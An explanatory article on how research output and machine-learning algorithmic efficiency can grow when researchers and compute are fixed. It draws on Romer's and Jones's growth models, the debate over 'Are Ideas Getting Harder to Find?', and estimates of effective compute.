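# Effective thinking time and algorithmic efficiency: technological progress when research effort and compute are fixed

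## What is held fixed and what can still grow

Effective thinking time is the amount of useful research thought that a laboratory or a whole society gets in a year. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Both can rise while the researchers, their working hours and their computer chips stay the same, because researchers find better ways of using what they have. Economists have long studied how far such gains can go. The question now matters in practice for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, because its methods improve quickly and AI systems do part of the research that produces later AI systems.

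In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow estimated how much of the growth in US output per worker between 1909 and 1949 came from better methods. Output per worker had more than doubled, while capital per worker (machines, buildings and the like) had grown by only about 30 per cent. Solow attributed 87.5 per cent of the gain to technical factors, as *Draft for comment* recounts. Economists call this remainder total factor productivity, and it covers technology, organisation and anything else that lets the same labour and capital produce more. But the research workforce grew enormously during the twentieth century, so the historical record combines the effects of using research effort better and having more of it. This section covers what can still grow when nobody adds researchers, hours or chips.

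### Effective thinking time

Four quantities multiply to give effective thinking time:

effective thinking time = number of researchers × hours worked × speed × yield of their methods

The yield is how much useful work the methods produce per hour. An institute with 100 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year gets 200,000 hours of thinking a year if we set their present speed and yield to 1. If better software and better-planned experiments then double the yield, the institute gets the equivalent of 400,000 of the old hours with the same staff and working hours. Without that improvement, it would have needed to hire another 100 researchers or have its existing staff work about 77 hours a week.

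This increase happens only once, and the institute gets 400,000 again in each of the following years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, puts growth in the number of human researchers at about 4 per cent a year. A workforce growing at that rate doubles in roughly 18 years, so the institute's improvement in methods matches that many years of hiring. After that, a rival that started level and kept hiring pulls ahead, unless the institute has improved its methods again. Output can keep growing at a constant headcount only if methods keep improving.

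The word "effective" causes some confusion here because economists who study research often count an "effective number of researchers", which measures spending. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains that this is the number of scientists a research budget could employ if all of it went on hiring them. If the institute's budget stays flat while the yield of its methods doubles, its effective thinking time doubles but its effective number of researchers stays the same.

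With AI researchers, the four terms are harder to separate. An AI system can run all 8,760 hours of the year, so longer hours offer little further gain. The number of AI researchers and their speed depend on the same chips. A company that doubles the computation it has for running models can run twice as many AI researchers or, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, give each one twice as much step-by-step reasoning. Better algorithms have a similar effect. If a data centre runs 1,000 copies of a model and a new method halves the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run 2,000 copies. "No more researchers" and "no more chips" are therefore different restrictions once some of the researchers are programs, because the number of researchers can still grow when the number of chips is fixed.

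### The reusability of ideas

A fixed set of people and machines can keep increasing its output only because using an idea does not use it up. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this fact. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, as with an hour of a surgeon's time or a computer chip. A design is nonrival, because one person's use of it does not keep others from using it. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and someone who can add cannot be in two places at once, whereas copying a design costs very little compared with creating it. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, points out that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while one new idea, such as the code for the first spreadsheet, can make any number of workers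 more productive.

Romer gives the example of a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. It can double its output by building a second factory and hiring another 100 workers, without designing the drive again. If it had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have made a 30-megabyte drive with the same factory and workers. Two factories and the better design would produce three times the original storage for twice the inputs. Let A stand for ideas, X for the rival inputs (here, factories and workers) and k for any number above 1. Then F(A, kX) = kF(A, X), but F(kA, kX) > kF(A, X). Multiplying the rival inputs by k multiplies output by k, and multiplying both ideas and rival inputs by k multiplies output by more than k.

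The single factory shows how an economy with fixed inputs can still grow. The better design raises its output of storage by half without adding workers or machines. The extra 10,000 hours of design work could have come from the same engineers, since a team that supplies 10,000 hours every year has put in 20,000 by the end of the second year. A constant research effort keeps producing ideas, which accumulate. It is much less clear how much the third year's hours would add, and this depends on whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

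The yield term in effective thinking time is partly an idea and partly a skill. All 100 researchers at the institute can adopt a written technique for planning experiments in the same week. Judging which experiment is worth running is closer to the ability to add, because each researcher has to acquire it separately and takes it with them when they retire. Trained AI models fall partly on each side of Romer's distinction. Anyone with the model's file can copy what it has learned for almost nothing, as with a design, but each running copy occupies chips.

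Nonrival ideas can still be unavailable to some people. Romer describes technology as partially excludable, because patents, legal bans on copying, or encryption can keep others from using it. Jones adds that societies sometimes forget ideas, as they did with the concrete of ancient Rome. AI companies guard their methods with mixed success. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists publications, rumours and training on the output of a competitor's model among the ways ideas spread. Some improvement under fixed inputs can thus come from existing ideas reaching people who lacked them.

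### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

In machine learning, "compute" means an amount of computation, usually counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call one algorithm twice as good as another if it achieves the same test result with half the compute. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, has then doubled.

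Suppose that training a model to score 70 on some test takes 10²⁴ operations, and that a new method brings this down to 5 × 10²³. A company can keep the saving. Or it can spend the full 10²⁴ operations anyway and get the better model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ under the old method. Half the compute for the same score amounts to twice the compute, and the term "effective compute" expresses this:

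effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A new method can save compute by making better use of a model's parameters, its training text, or both. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues define effective versions of both. If a new method makes each parameter as effective as 1.25 old ones, and each piece of text as effective as 1.6, effective compute doubles, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.

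In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a roughly 300,000-fold increase in compute, which came from hardware and spending, by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured on an image-recognition task over the same years. They called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. If the largest runs of 2018 had used no more compute than those of 2012, only the efficiency gain would have remained. Even that assumes that researchers would have found the same methods without the extra compute, which is far from obvious.

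The definition is hard to apply because better training data also lowers the compute that a given score requires, and most estimates cannot separate this effect from that of better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore uses the term "software progress", and one of its newsletter essays suggests that most of the measured gain may come from data. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one, also complicates the measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. This counts as an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but the figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does not let a company that has reached the limit of its compute build anything better than the teacher, and under fixed compute,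 reaching a new level of performance matters much more than reaching an old one with less compute.

Hernandez and Brown counted only the compute used in each model's final training run. On that measure, a method that took thousands of trial runs to discover scores the same as an equally efficient one that somebody guessed on the first try.

### Three meanings of "fixed compute"

Nobody has yet had to do AI research with fixed compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget. Researchers' claims about the fixed case are therefore inferences from years of rapid growth. These claims also depend on which compute they assume is fixed, because AI companies use compute to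 train final models, run experiments and run the models they already have.

A limit on training compute would cap the size of the run that produces the finished model. Some methods save a larger share of compute on larger runs. For example, a technique that halves the compute needed to train a small model might cut it by nine-tenths for a model a thousand times bigger. The measured efficiency of such a technique therefore rises as training runs grow, even without further invention. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, from small-scale experiments extrapolated to much larger runs, that this effect may account for most of the algorithmic progress that earlier studies had credited to new inventions. If so, much of that progress would stop when runs stopped growing.

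Researchers use experiment compute to find out which ideas work, and its budget is far larger than the one for final training runs. According to Denain and Wu, final runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If the experiment budget stopped growing, researchers could still have ideas but could test fewer of them at full size, and small tests can mislead. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* noted that some algorithms work only at large scale, while others look promising in small trials and then disappoint. They also saw ways to get more from the same chips, such as catching bugs sooner and stopping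 hopeless runs early, though they disagreed about whether this would matter much.

How much a shortage of experiments would slow progress depends on how well extra thought can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which a producer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. When σ is near 0, the inputs have to be used together, like a left shoe and a right one; when it is above 1, either can largely replace the other. If σ for thought and experiments were near 0, a laboratory with a million brilliant researchers but no more chips than before would soon gain nothing from the extra thought.

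Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model, whether the model is answering a customer or doing research. A fixed supply limits how many AI researchers can run at once and how fast. Their effective thinking time can then rise only if each copy needs less compute or does better work with the same amount. Efficiency in running models differs from efficiency in training them, although *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the two improve roughly together. AI researchers also compete with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference to earn its revenue and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development.

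These uses overlap, since making artificial training data is itself inference, and a company can move many of its chips from one use to another. A cap on a company's total compute therefore restricts it less than a cap on each use. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. With its total compute fixed, it could have doubled the compute for final runs by cutting everything else by a ninth. It could not have kept doubling it for long, because a tenfold increase would have left nothing for experiments.

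## Progress with a constant number of researchers

Theories of growth differ on how much a research team of constant size adds to technology each year. In Romer's 1990 model, the team raises the level of technology by the same percentage every year indefinitely. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, the team keeps making progress, but the percentage shrinks over time. The evidence favours Jones's model, although economists still argue about why the percentage shrinks.

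### Romer's assumption and Jones's correction

Romer assumed that the flow of new ideas is proportional both to the number of researchers and to the stock of ideas they start with. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort, then

dA/dt = δ R A

Here dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per year, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Suppose 100 researchers raise A from 1 to 1.02 in a year. When A is 10, the same 100 researchers raise it by 0.2 a year, which is again 2 per cent. Two hundred researchers would raise it by 4 per cent. Romer knew that a larger stock of ideas might instead make discovery harder, but he left this out because he saw no evidence of it in recent history (quoted in Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*).

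If Romer's equation were right, a growing research workforce would make growth speed up. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. US income per person has grown by around 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with far more researchers at the end than at the beginning. Jones therefore loosened the equation:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

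The duplication exponent λ describes how research output changes with the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41 per cent more, because some of them repeat each other's work. The difficulty exponent β describes how the existing level of technology affects the next advance. With β at 0 and λ at 1, the equation is Romer's. With β between 0 and 1, a given team's gains grow in absolute terms as technology advances but shrink in percentage terms. When β is 1, the absolute gains stay the same, and when it is above 1, they shrink too.

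Other economists in the 1990s tried to keep Romer's conclusion while dropping the prediction of ever faster growth. *Growth* (Jones 1998) reviews their models, in which a larger population makes a larger variety of products, so the research team for each product stays the same size. Growth depends on the size of that team. These models allow exponential growth with a constant population, but only if β is zero within each product, which economists can check by looking at single products.

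### What constant effort produces

Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). When R is fixed and β is above zero, each advance in A lowers this rate. To get the whole path, multiply the original equation by A^(β−1). The right-hand side becomes δR^λ, which is constant, and the left-hand side becomes the rate of change of A^β/β. So A^β rises by the same amount every year:

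A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β δ R^λ t

This is a straight line with no ceiling, so A eventually passes any level. If g(0) is the growth rate at the start, the growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g(0) / (1 + β g(0) t)

which falls towards zero without reaching it. The simplest case has λ and β both equal to 1. If A starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent in the first year, it gains 0.1 in every later year as well.

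| Rise in A | Years this takes | Years since the start | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 to 4 | 20 | 30 | 2.5% |
| 4 to 8 | 40 | 70 | 1.25% |
| 8 to 16 | 80 | 150 | 0.6% |

Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under Romer's assumption, a team that started out growing A at the same 10 per cent a year would double it about every seven years, and after 150 years A would be above three million instead of 16. For other values of β, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last.

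### The return to research

Now let research effort grow at a steady rate. Technology can then also grow steadily, provided that the extra effort exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. This happens when R^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, so that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. If r is 2, technology doubles twice each time effort doubles. If r is 0.5, effort has to double twice for technology to double once. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort (the total of all past effort) grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

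With constant effort, the running total doubles only as time passes. Over a long period, each doubling of the total brings 1/β doublings of technology. This equals r if λ is 1. If λ is below 1, it exceeds r, because a small team working for a long time duplicates less work than a large team working for a short time.

The difference matters for interpreting the historical record, in which effort almost always rose. Dividing the growth of technology by the growth of effort gives r but not λ and β separately, and progress under constant effort depends on β.

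### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of Romer's assumption. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If Romer is right, this ratio stays constant. The paper measures the number of researchers using the "effective" count described earlier, which is based on the wage of highly educated workers.

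The main example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, around 35 per cent a year, held from 1971 to 2014. The paper measures research effort by adding up research spending by chip companies and their equipment suppliers. Effort rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. The size of the fall depends on what one counts. Bui (2025), a set of slides of the same title, lists the paper's alternative estimates, which range from a factor of 5 to a factor of 26 for the industry and reach 347 for Intel alone.

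The researchers compared growth in crop yields per acre between 1969 and 2009 with public and private research spending. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold, yet yields grew no faster, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. Including research on protecting crops from pests and weeds, which also raises yields, reduces the fall for corn to a factor of 12. Cotton is an exception, as its research productivity on this broader count rose by 1.3 per cent a year.

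Spending figures for particular diseases are hard to get, so for medicine "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses counts of scientific publications and clinical trials to measure research effort, and years of life saved to measure output. In 1985, each publication reporting a cancer trial was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the gain had fallen to just over one year. Research productivity against cancer had risen considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so productivity in a field can rise for a time before it declines.

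New fields could still make up for the exhaustion of old ones. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) addresses this possibility with figures for the entire US economy. It compares growth in total factor productivity with investment in research and other intellectual products, including software, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall. At this pace, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

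The working paper estimates β from these results, assuming that λ is 1. The first two columns of figures in the table below are from the paper. The other two are calculated from those figures using the formula for constant effort.

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until growth rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 10.6 times | 19 years |
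| Moore's law | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 15 years |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 147 times | 10 years |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times | 16 years |
| Soybeans, seed research only | −7.3% | 6.3 | 79 times | 14 years |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4% | 3.8 | 14 times | 23 years |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 29 years |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | 0.5 times | growth speeds up |
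| Wheat, seed research only | −6.1% | 6.8 | 111 times | 16 years |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 3.7 | 13 times | 30 years |
| Listed US firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times | 9 years |

Total factor productivity in the whole economy has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, which doubles it every 46 years. If research effort stopped growing, the next doubling would take nearly 190 years and the one after that about 2,000.

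Chips have the lowest positive β in the table. According to the formula, if companies had kept chip research at its 1971 level, transistors per chip would have increased roughly a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-millionfold. By then, the count would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips made this expansion worth the cost.

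A low β does not mean that growth lasts longer, as the last column shows. With constant effort, the growth rate for chips would halve a little sooner than that of the economy, though it would start at 35 per cent rather than 1.5 per cent. The value of β also depends on how we measure progress. If we measured chips by the square root of their transistor count, the growth rate would be half as large and β twice as large, but the growth rate would still halve after 15 years.

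If researchers duplicate one another's work, progress under constant effort slows less than all these figures suggest. If λ is 0.5, the return r for the whole economy stays at about 0.3, because the data determine it, but β drops to 1.7. Growth would then take 38 years to halve, and each doubling would take about three times as long as the previous one, instead of ten times. Nobody has tested which is right by holding research effort constant for decades.

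### Disputes over the measurements

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, first object to the unit Bloom et al. use to count ideas. Chip researchers became 18 times less productive if one idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but 64,197 times more productive if it adds a fixed number of transistors. Equitable Growth, a US research organisation, makes a similar complaint in a post. After 25 doublings a chip holds about 32 million times as many transistors, and Equitable Growth sees nothing odd in a further doubling taking 25 times as many researchers as the first.

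Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose their definition for convenience and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Measuring gains in percentage or absolute terms makes no difference to progress under constant effort. When β is 0.2 in Jones's equation, the percentage gain per researcher falls slowly while the absolute gain rises enormously, so both of Guzey and colleagues' figures describe the same curve.

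They also found that most of the series in the paper do not grow exponentially. Crop yields and US total factor productivity rose in roughly straight lines. For life expectancy, the paper switched from percentage gains to years gained, and a different choice could have turned the result for medicine into a slight improvement. This inconsistency makes the medical results hard to compare with the others, but it does not defend Romer's model against the paper's evidence. If yields rose by the same number of bushels each year while seed research grew many times over, then each researcher was adding fewer bushels, so the decline appears in absolute terms too.

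Total factor productivity is a less reliable measure. In the United States it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Guzey and colleagues conclude that total factor productivity should never be used to measure innovation, because it also reflects recessions and how an economy allocates its workers, and it misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia.

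According to Bui's summary, the published paper replies that errors of this kind would have to be implausibly large. Research inputs double every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could be constant only if the true growth rate doubled just as often. If true growth was 1 per cent a year in the 1930s, a 23-fold rise in effort would imply 23 per cent a year by the 2000s. Correcting for a constant understatement of growth would not close that gap. The reply is convincing about the direction of the trend, but it gives much less reason to trust the value of 3.4 for β, which comes from dividing by a badly measured growth rate.

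Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise in effort behind Moore's law into a fall. The first excludes research unrelated to semiconductors, which reduces the rise to 8-fold. The paper also makes this adjustment in one of its alternatives. The other three are guesses that only half of the remaining research was about transistor density, that the average researcher had become a quarter as productive because the most talented people had moved into software, and that ageing companies had become half as effective. Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

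A recalculation on the blog Nintil counted only spending by the chip manufacturer TSMC and the suppliers of chip-making equipment, leaving out chip design. By this count, research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, whether adjusted for researchers' wages or for consumer prices. Chip density grew about 400-fold over the same period, at the usual 35 per cent a year. The decline in research productivity is therefore one of the safer findings in this literature, although its size is uncertain.

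### Hard ideas or failing institutions

The essay on Nintil confirms the result, finding that no plausible selection of the data gives constant research productivity in any decade, but questions what it means. One could conclude that research has been deteriorating since the 1930s, or that Romer's equation was never a sensible benchmark. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the essay, takes the second view and thinks we should expect exponentially growing inputs to yield constant progress.

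Neither the essay nor Jones's equation explains why problems get harder faster than tools get better. The particle accelerators at CERN are far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but physicists now have computers and better materials to build them with. The exponent β records only the net result of harder problems and better tools in the past, so a field that found much better tools could depart from that trend.

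Some writers blame organisations, rather than a shortage of ideas, for diminishing returns to research. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* urges readers to look for other explanations before concluding that diminishing returns are inherent in discovery. The chip industry may be an example. According to Nintil, Intel's research spending rose by a factor of 6.7 between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose by a factor of 2.4. Yet AMD's processors became about six times faster from 2016 to 2020, while Intel's became 1.5 times faster. AMD started from further behind and may have learned from Intel's work, so the comparison does not prove that Intel had become a worse place to do research.

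The most thorough evidence for this side comes from Fort and colleagues, who linked US patents to confidential census records on firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, as did counts weighted by citations or breakthroughs. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent later obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s the figure was 4.8 per cent. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents do not explain declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and list regulation and market structure among the other things that affect growth.

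However, patents differ in how much progress they represent, and many valuable ideas are never patented. In the same census data, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, as Bloom and colleagues also found. The dispute is therefore about the cause of the divergence, which matters when research effort is constant because β ties the slowdown to the advance of technology itself. If growth slowed because institutions got worse, a country that repaired them could grow faster with the same number of researchers. But reform would not make β zero, and growth would still fade afterwards if ideas also get harder to find.

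The expansion of research may itself have lowered average research productivity by drawing in people with less talent for research. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who find that this effect reduces measured research productivity, but only temporarily. Bloom and colleagues account for it by assuming that less able researchers earn less, so a given budget counts as the same effort whatever the researchers' ability. If pay tracks ability less closely than this assumes, part of the measured decline comes from hiring less able researchers, and a research workforce of constant size would avoid that part.

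### Why harder ideas need not mean stagnation

Ideas got harder to find throughout the twentieth century, by Bloom and colleagues' own figures, yet growth was fast. Falling research productivity is what one would expect when research succeeds and expands. The chip industry had one of the steepest declines in research productivity and by far the fastest progress. *Draft for comment* argues that readers from outside academic economics have misunderstood Bloom and colleagues' paper as a forecast that progress will end, which is how the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" sounds.

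Stagnation also requires research effort to stop growing, and even then it would be gradual. With β at 3.4 and growth starting at 1.5 per cent a year, total factor productivity would still be about 45 per cent higher after 50 years of constant effort, though growth would have slowed to about 0.4 per cent a year.

Research effort could well stop growing. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20 per cent of US growth since 1950, yet it is the only source of research effort in his model that can keep expanding indefinitely. The rest came from longer schooling, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people in research. Each of these has a limit, since years of schooling are bounded by lifespan and the share of people in research can't exceed 100 per cent.

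Jones also asks whether a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth by becoming steadily more skilled. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive. Someone with 20 years of education is then about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but the next generation will be no more productive than that if they also study for 20 years, so the gain comes only once. For skill to grow exponentially, people whose parents were twice as skilled would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

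## Better methods of research

People do not seem to learn faster than their parents did, but they inherit better tools. If research methods improve along with technology, a constant number of researchers supplies more effective thinking time each year, which could make up for the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In most fields that economists have measured, better methods have made up for only part of that rise.

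### How fast methods must improve

Suppose that the yield of an hour's research rises with the level of technology as A^η. The exponent η describes how strongly a technology helps the people who work on it. If η is 1, an hour yields twice as much each time the technology doubles, and if η is 0.5, it yields 41 per cent more. R researchers then do the work of R × A^η researchers with the original methods. Charles Jones's equation becomes

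dA/dt = δ (R A^η)^λ A^(1−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(λη − β)

With R constant, only the last factor changes, so the outcome depends on whether λη or β is larger.

- If λη is below β, growth slows as A rises. The path is the same as under constant effort without better methods, except that β − λη takes the place of β.
- If λη equals β, better methods exactly cancel the extra difficulty, and A grows by the same percentage every year.
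- If λη is above β, each advance speeds up the next. Writing m for λη − β and g(0) for the initial growth rate, A(t) = A(0) × (1 − m g(0) t)^(−1/m). This becomes infinite after 1/(m g(0)) years, so the equation must stop describing any real technology before then.

The table shows the earlier example with different values of η added. In that example, λ and β are both 1, and A starts at 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent.

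| η | Years until A is 2 | Until A is 4 | Until A is 8 | Until A is 16 | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 37 | 60 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 40% |

If η is 0.5, better methods bring the team 90 years sooner to an A of 16, but the growth rate still falls over time. If η is 1.5, the formula gives an infinite A after 20 years.

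The same three cases appear in Ben Hoffman's blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, which models an AI system that works on itself. The system's intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to I^α, where α corresponds to 1 + λη − β here. I grows polynomially when α is between 0 and 1, grows exponentially when α is 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time when α is greater than 1.

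The borderline value of η is β/λ, which is one divided by the return to research. This value is high for the whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, so η would have to be 3.2, which means every doubling of technology would have to make an hour of research about nine times as productive. For computer chips, with β at 0.2 and λ at 1, a 15 per cent improvement in research productivity per doubling would be enough.

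These thresholds apply to improvements beyond those of the past, because the estimates of β already include the effect of better tools. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as salaries. If a laboratory replaces a computer with a faster one at the same price, its measured effort does not change, and any extra discoveries count as higher research productivity. They therefore estimate β − λη. This was positive for everything in the earlier table except cotton with crop protection, so in the other cases better methods had not kept up with rising difficulty.

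That conclusion depends on λ being well above zero. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring such equations, points out that Bloom and colleagues assume this, and that neither their paper nor their data contain evidence for it. If extra researchers added almost nothing, technology could have grown steadily mostly for other reasons. The survey finds no particular support in the raw data for the view that a growing number of researchers drove US productivity growth.

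### One better method, or a steady supply

A single improvement in methods raises the growth rate only temporarily when β − λη is positive. Suppose a team doubles its yield once. Growth doubles immediately (if λ is 1), but the faster advance uses up the easier ideas sooner, and in the long run the growth rate returns to what it would have been. The technology stays ahead of where it would have been by a factor of 2^(1/β), using the measured β. This is a permanent gain of 23 per cent for the US economy and 32-fold for chips, where difficulty rises much more slowly.

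Tools can also come from outside a field. Higher corn yields don't help corn breeders think, so η is close to zero for corn, but breeders benefit from computers and genetics that other people developed. If outside tools raise the yield of an hour by a steady percentage each year, the effect is the same as increasing the number of researchers at that rate, and the field's technology can grow at the return to research times that percentage. With a return of 0.3, raising the yield by an extra 5 per cent a year would sustain growth of 1.5 per cent, about the US average, without more researchers. The toolmakers would then need their own source of steady improvement.

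### Instruments, experiments and teams

Some instruments let researchers do what no amount of thought could do before. Lenses were first used directly, in spectacles, but they also opened new fields of study through microscopes and telescopes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) treats this indirect effect as the more important one. Economists have rarely isolated what an instrument adds, but Helmers and Overman (2017) studied the effect of Britain's Diamond Light Source, a synchrotron that produces intense X-rays for studying materials and molecules. After it opened, scientists nearby published more than scientists elsewhere in the country (cited in Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*). This supports the view that equipment raises output, though papers are a poor measure of discoveries, and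 a synchrotron is itself a large research expense.

Most academic research uses little capital. Besiroglu and colleagues report that US universities spent about 4 per cent of their direct research budgets on equipment and software, and that even physics and materials science spent only around 15 per cent.

Statistics can make research more productive without new equipment. Suppose a plant scientist wants to test three fertilisers and needs four plots with each fertiliser and four without it for a reliable comparison. Testing them one at a time takes 16 plots: four untreated, and four for each fertiliser. A factorial design uses all eight combinations of the three fertilisers, one per plot. Each fertiliser is present on four plots and absent from four, so eight plots give comparisons as precise as the 16 did. With seven fertilisers, a more elaborate design still needs only eight plots, compared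 with 32 when testing one at a time, provided that the fertilisers' effects add up.

Division of labour lets a group know more than any one of its members could learn. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Benjamin Jones, 2008) gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person in the world who did, joined them. In Benjamin Jones's data on US patents, the average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, with increases in all 36 technological categories he examined. Larger teams are partly an improvement in method and partly a drawback, since each patent now takes more people.

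### Methods of inventing

Some discoveries change how a whole field makes discoveries. In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. He called the technique "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it repeatedly to make varieties suited to different places. Cockburn and colleagues distinguish such methods by how widely they apply. Genetically engineered mice, for example, transformed biomedical research but have no use in aerospace engineering.

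Even a method as powerful as hybrid corn, which kept yields rising for decades, did not produce steady percentage growth from constant effort. In an essay published by the OECD reviewing the work by Bloom and colleagues and its critics, M. Clancy of the Institute for Progress describes US agricultural research as roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. Corn yields rose linearly, by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 to 150 bushels, so their growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent.

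Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, applies far more widely. Cockburn and colleagues proposed that it is a general method of invention, because so many research problems involve classifying or predicting things. One of their examples is the company Atomwise, which trained networks to predict how candidate drug molecules would behave, so that chemists could test fewer of them. To see whether the method was spreading, Cockburn and colleagues sorted about 96,000 publications on AI from 1990 to 2015 into robotics, systems based on symbols, and systems that learn. Publications applying learning systems outside computer science more than doubled in the seven years after 2009, to just under half of all AI publications. This shows that researchers in many fields took up the method, but not that they found more per hour.

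Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021, which either classify images or locate objects in them. They estimated how progress depended on the compute each model used and on the human input, meaning the team's skill as inferred from its members' publication records. Doubling the compute was associated with 11 to 13 per cent faster progress, and doubling the human input with 21 to 23 per cent. These estimates imply that laboratories in a competitive market should spend between 29 and 44 per cent of their budgets on compute. In most US science and engineering, the share spent on equipment is below 20 per cent.

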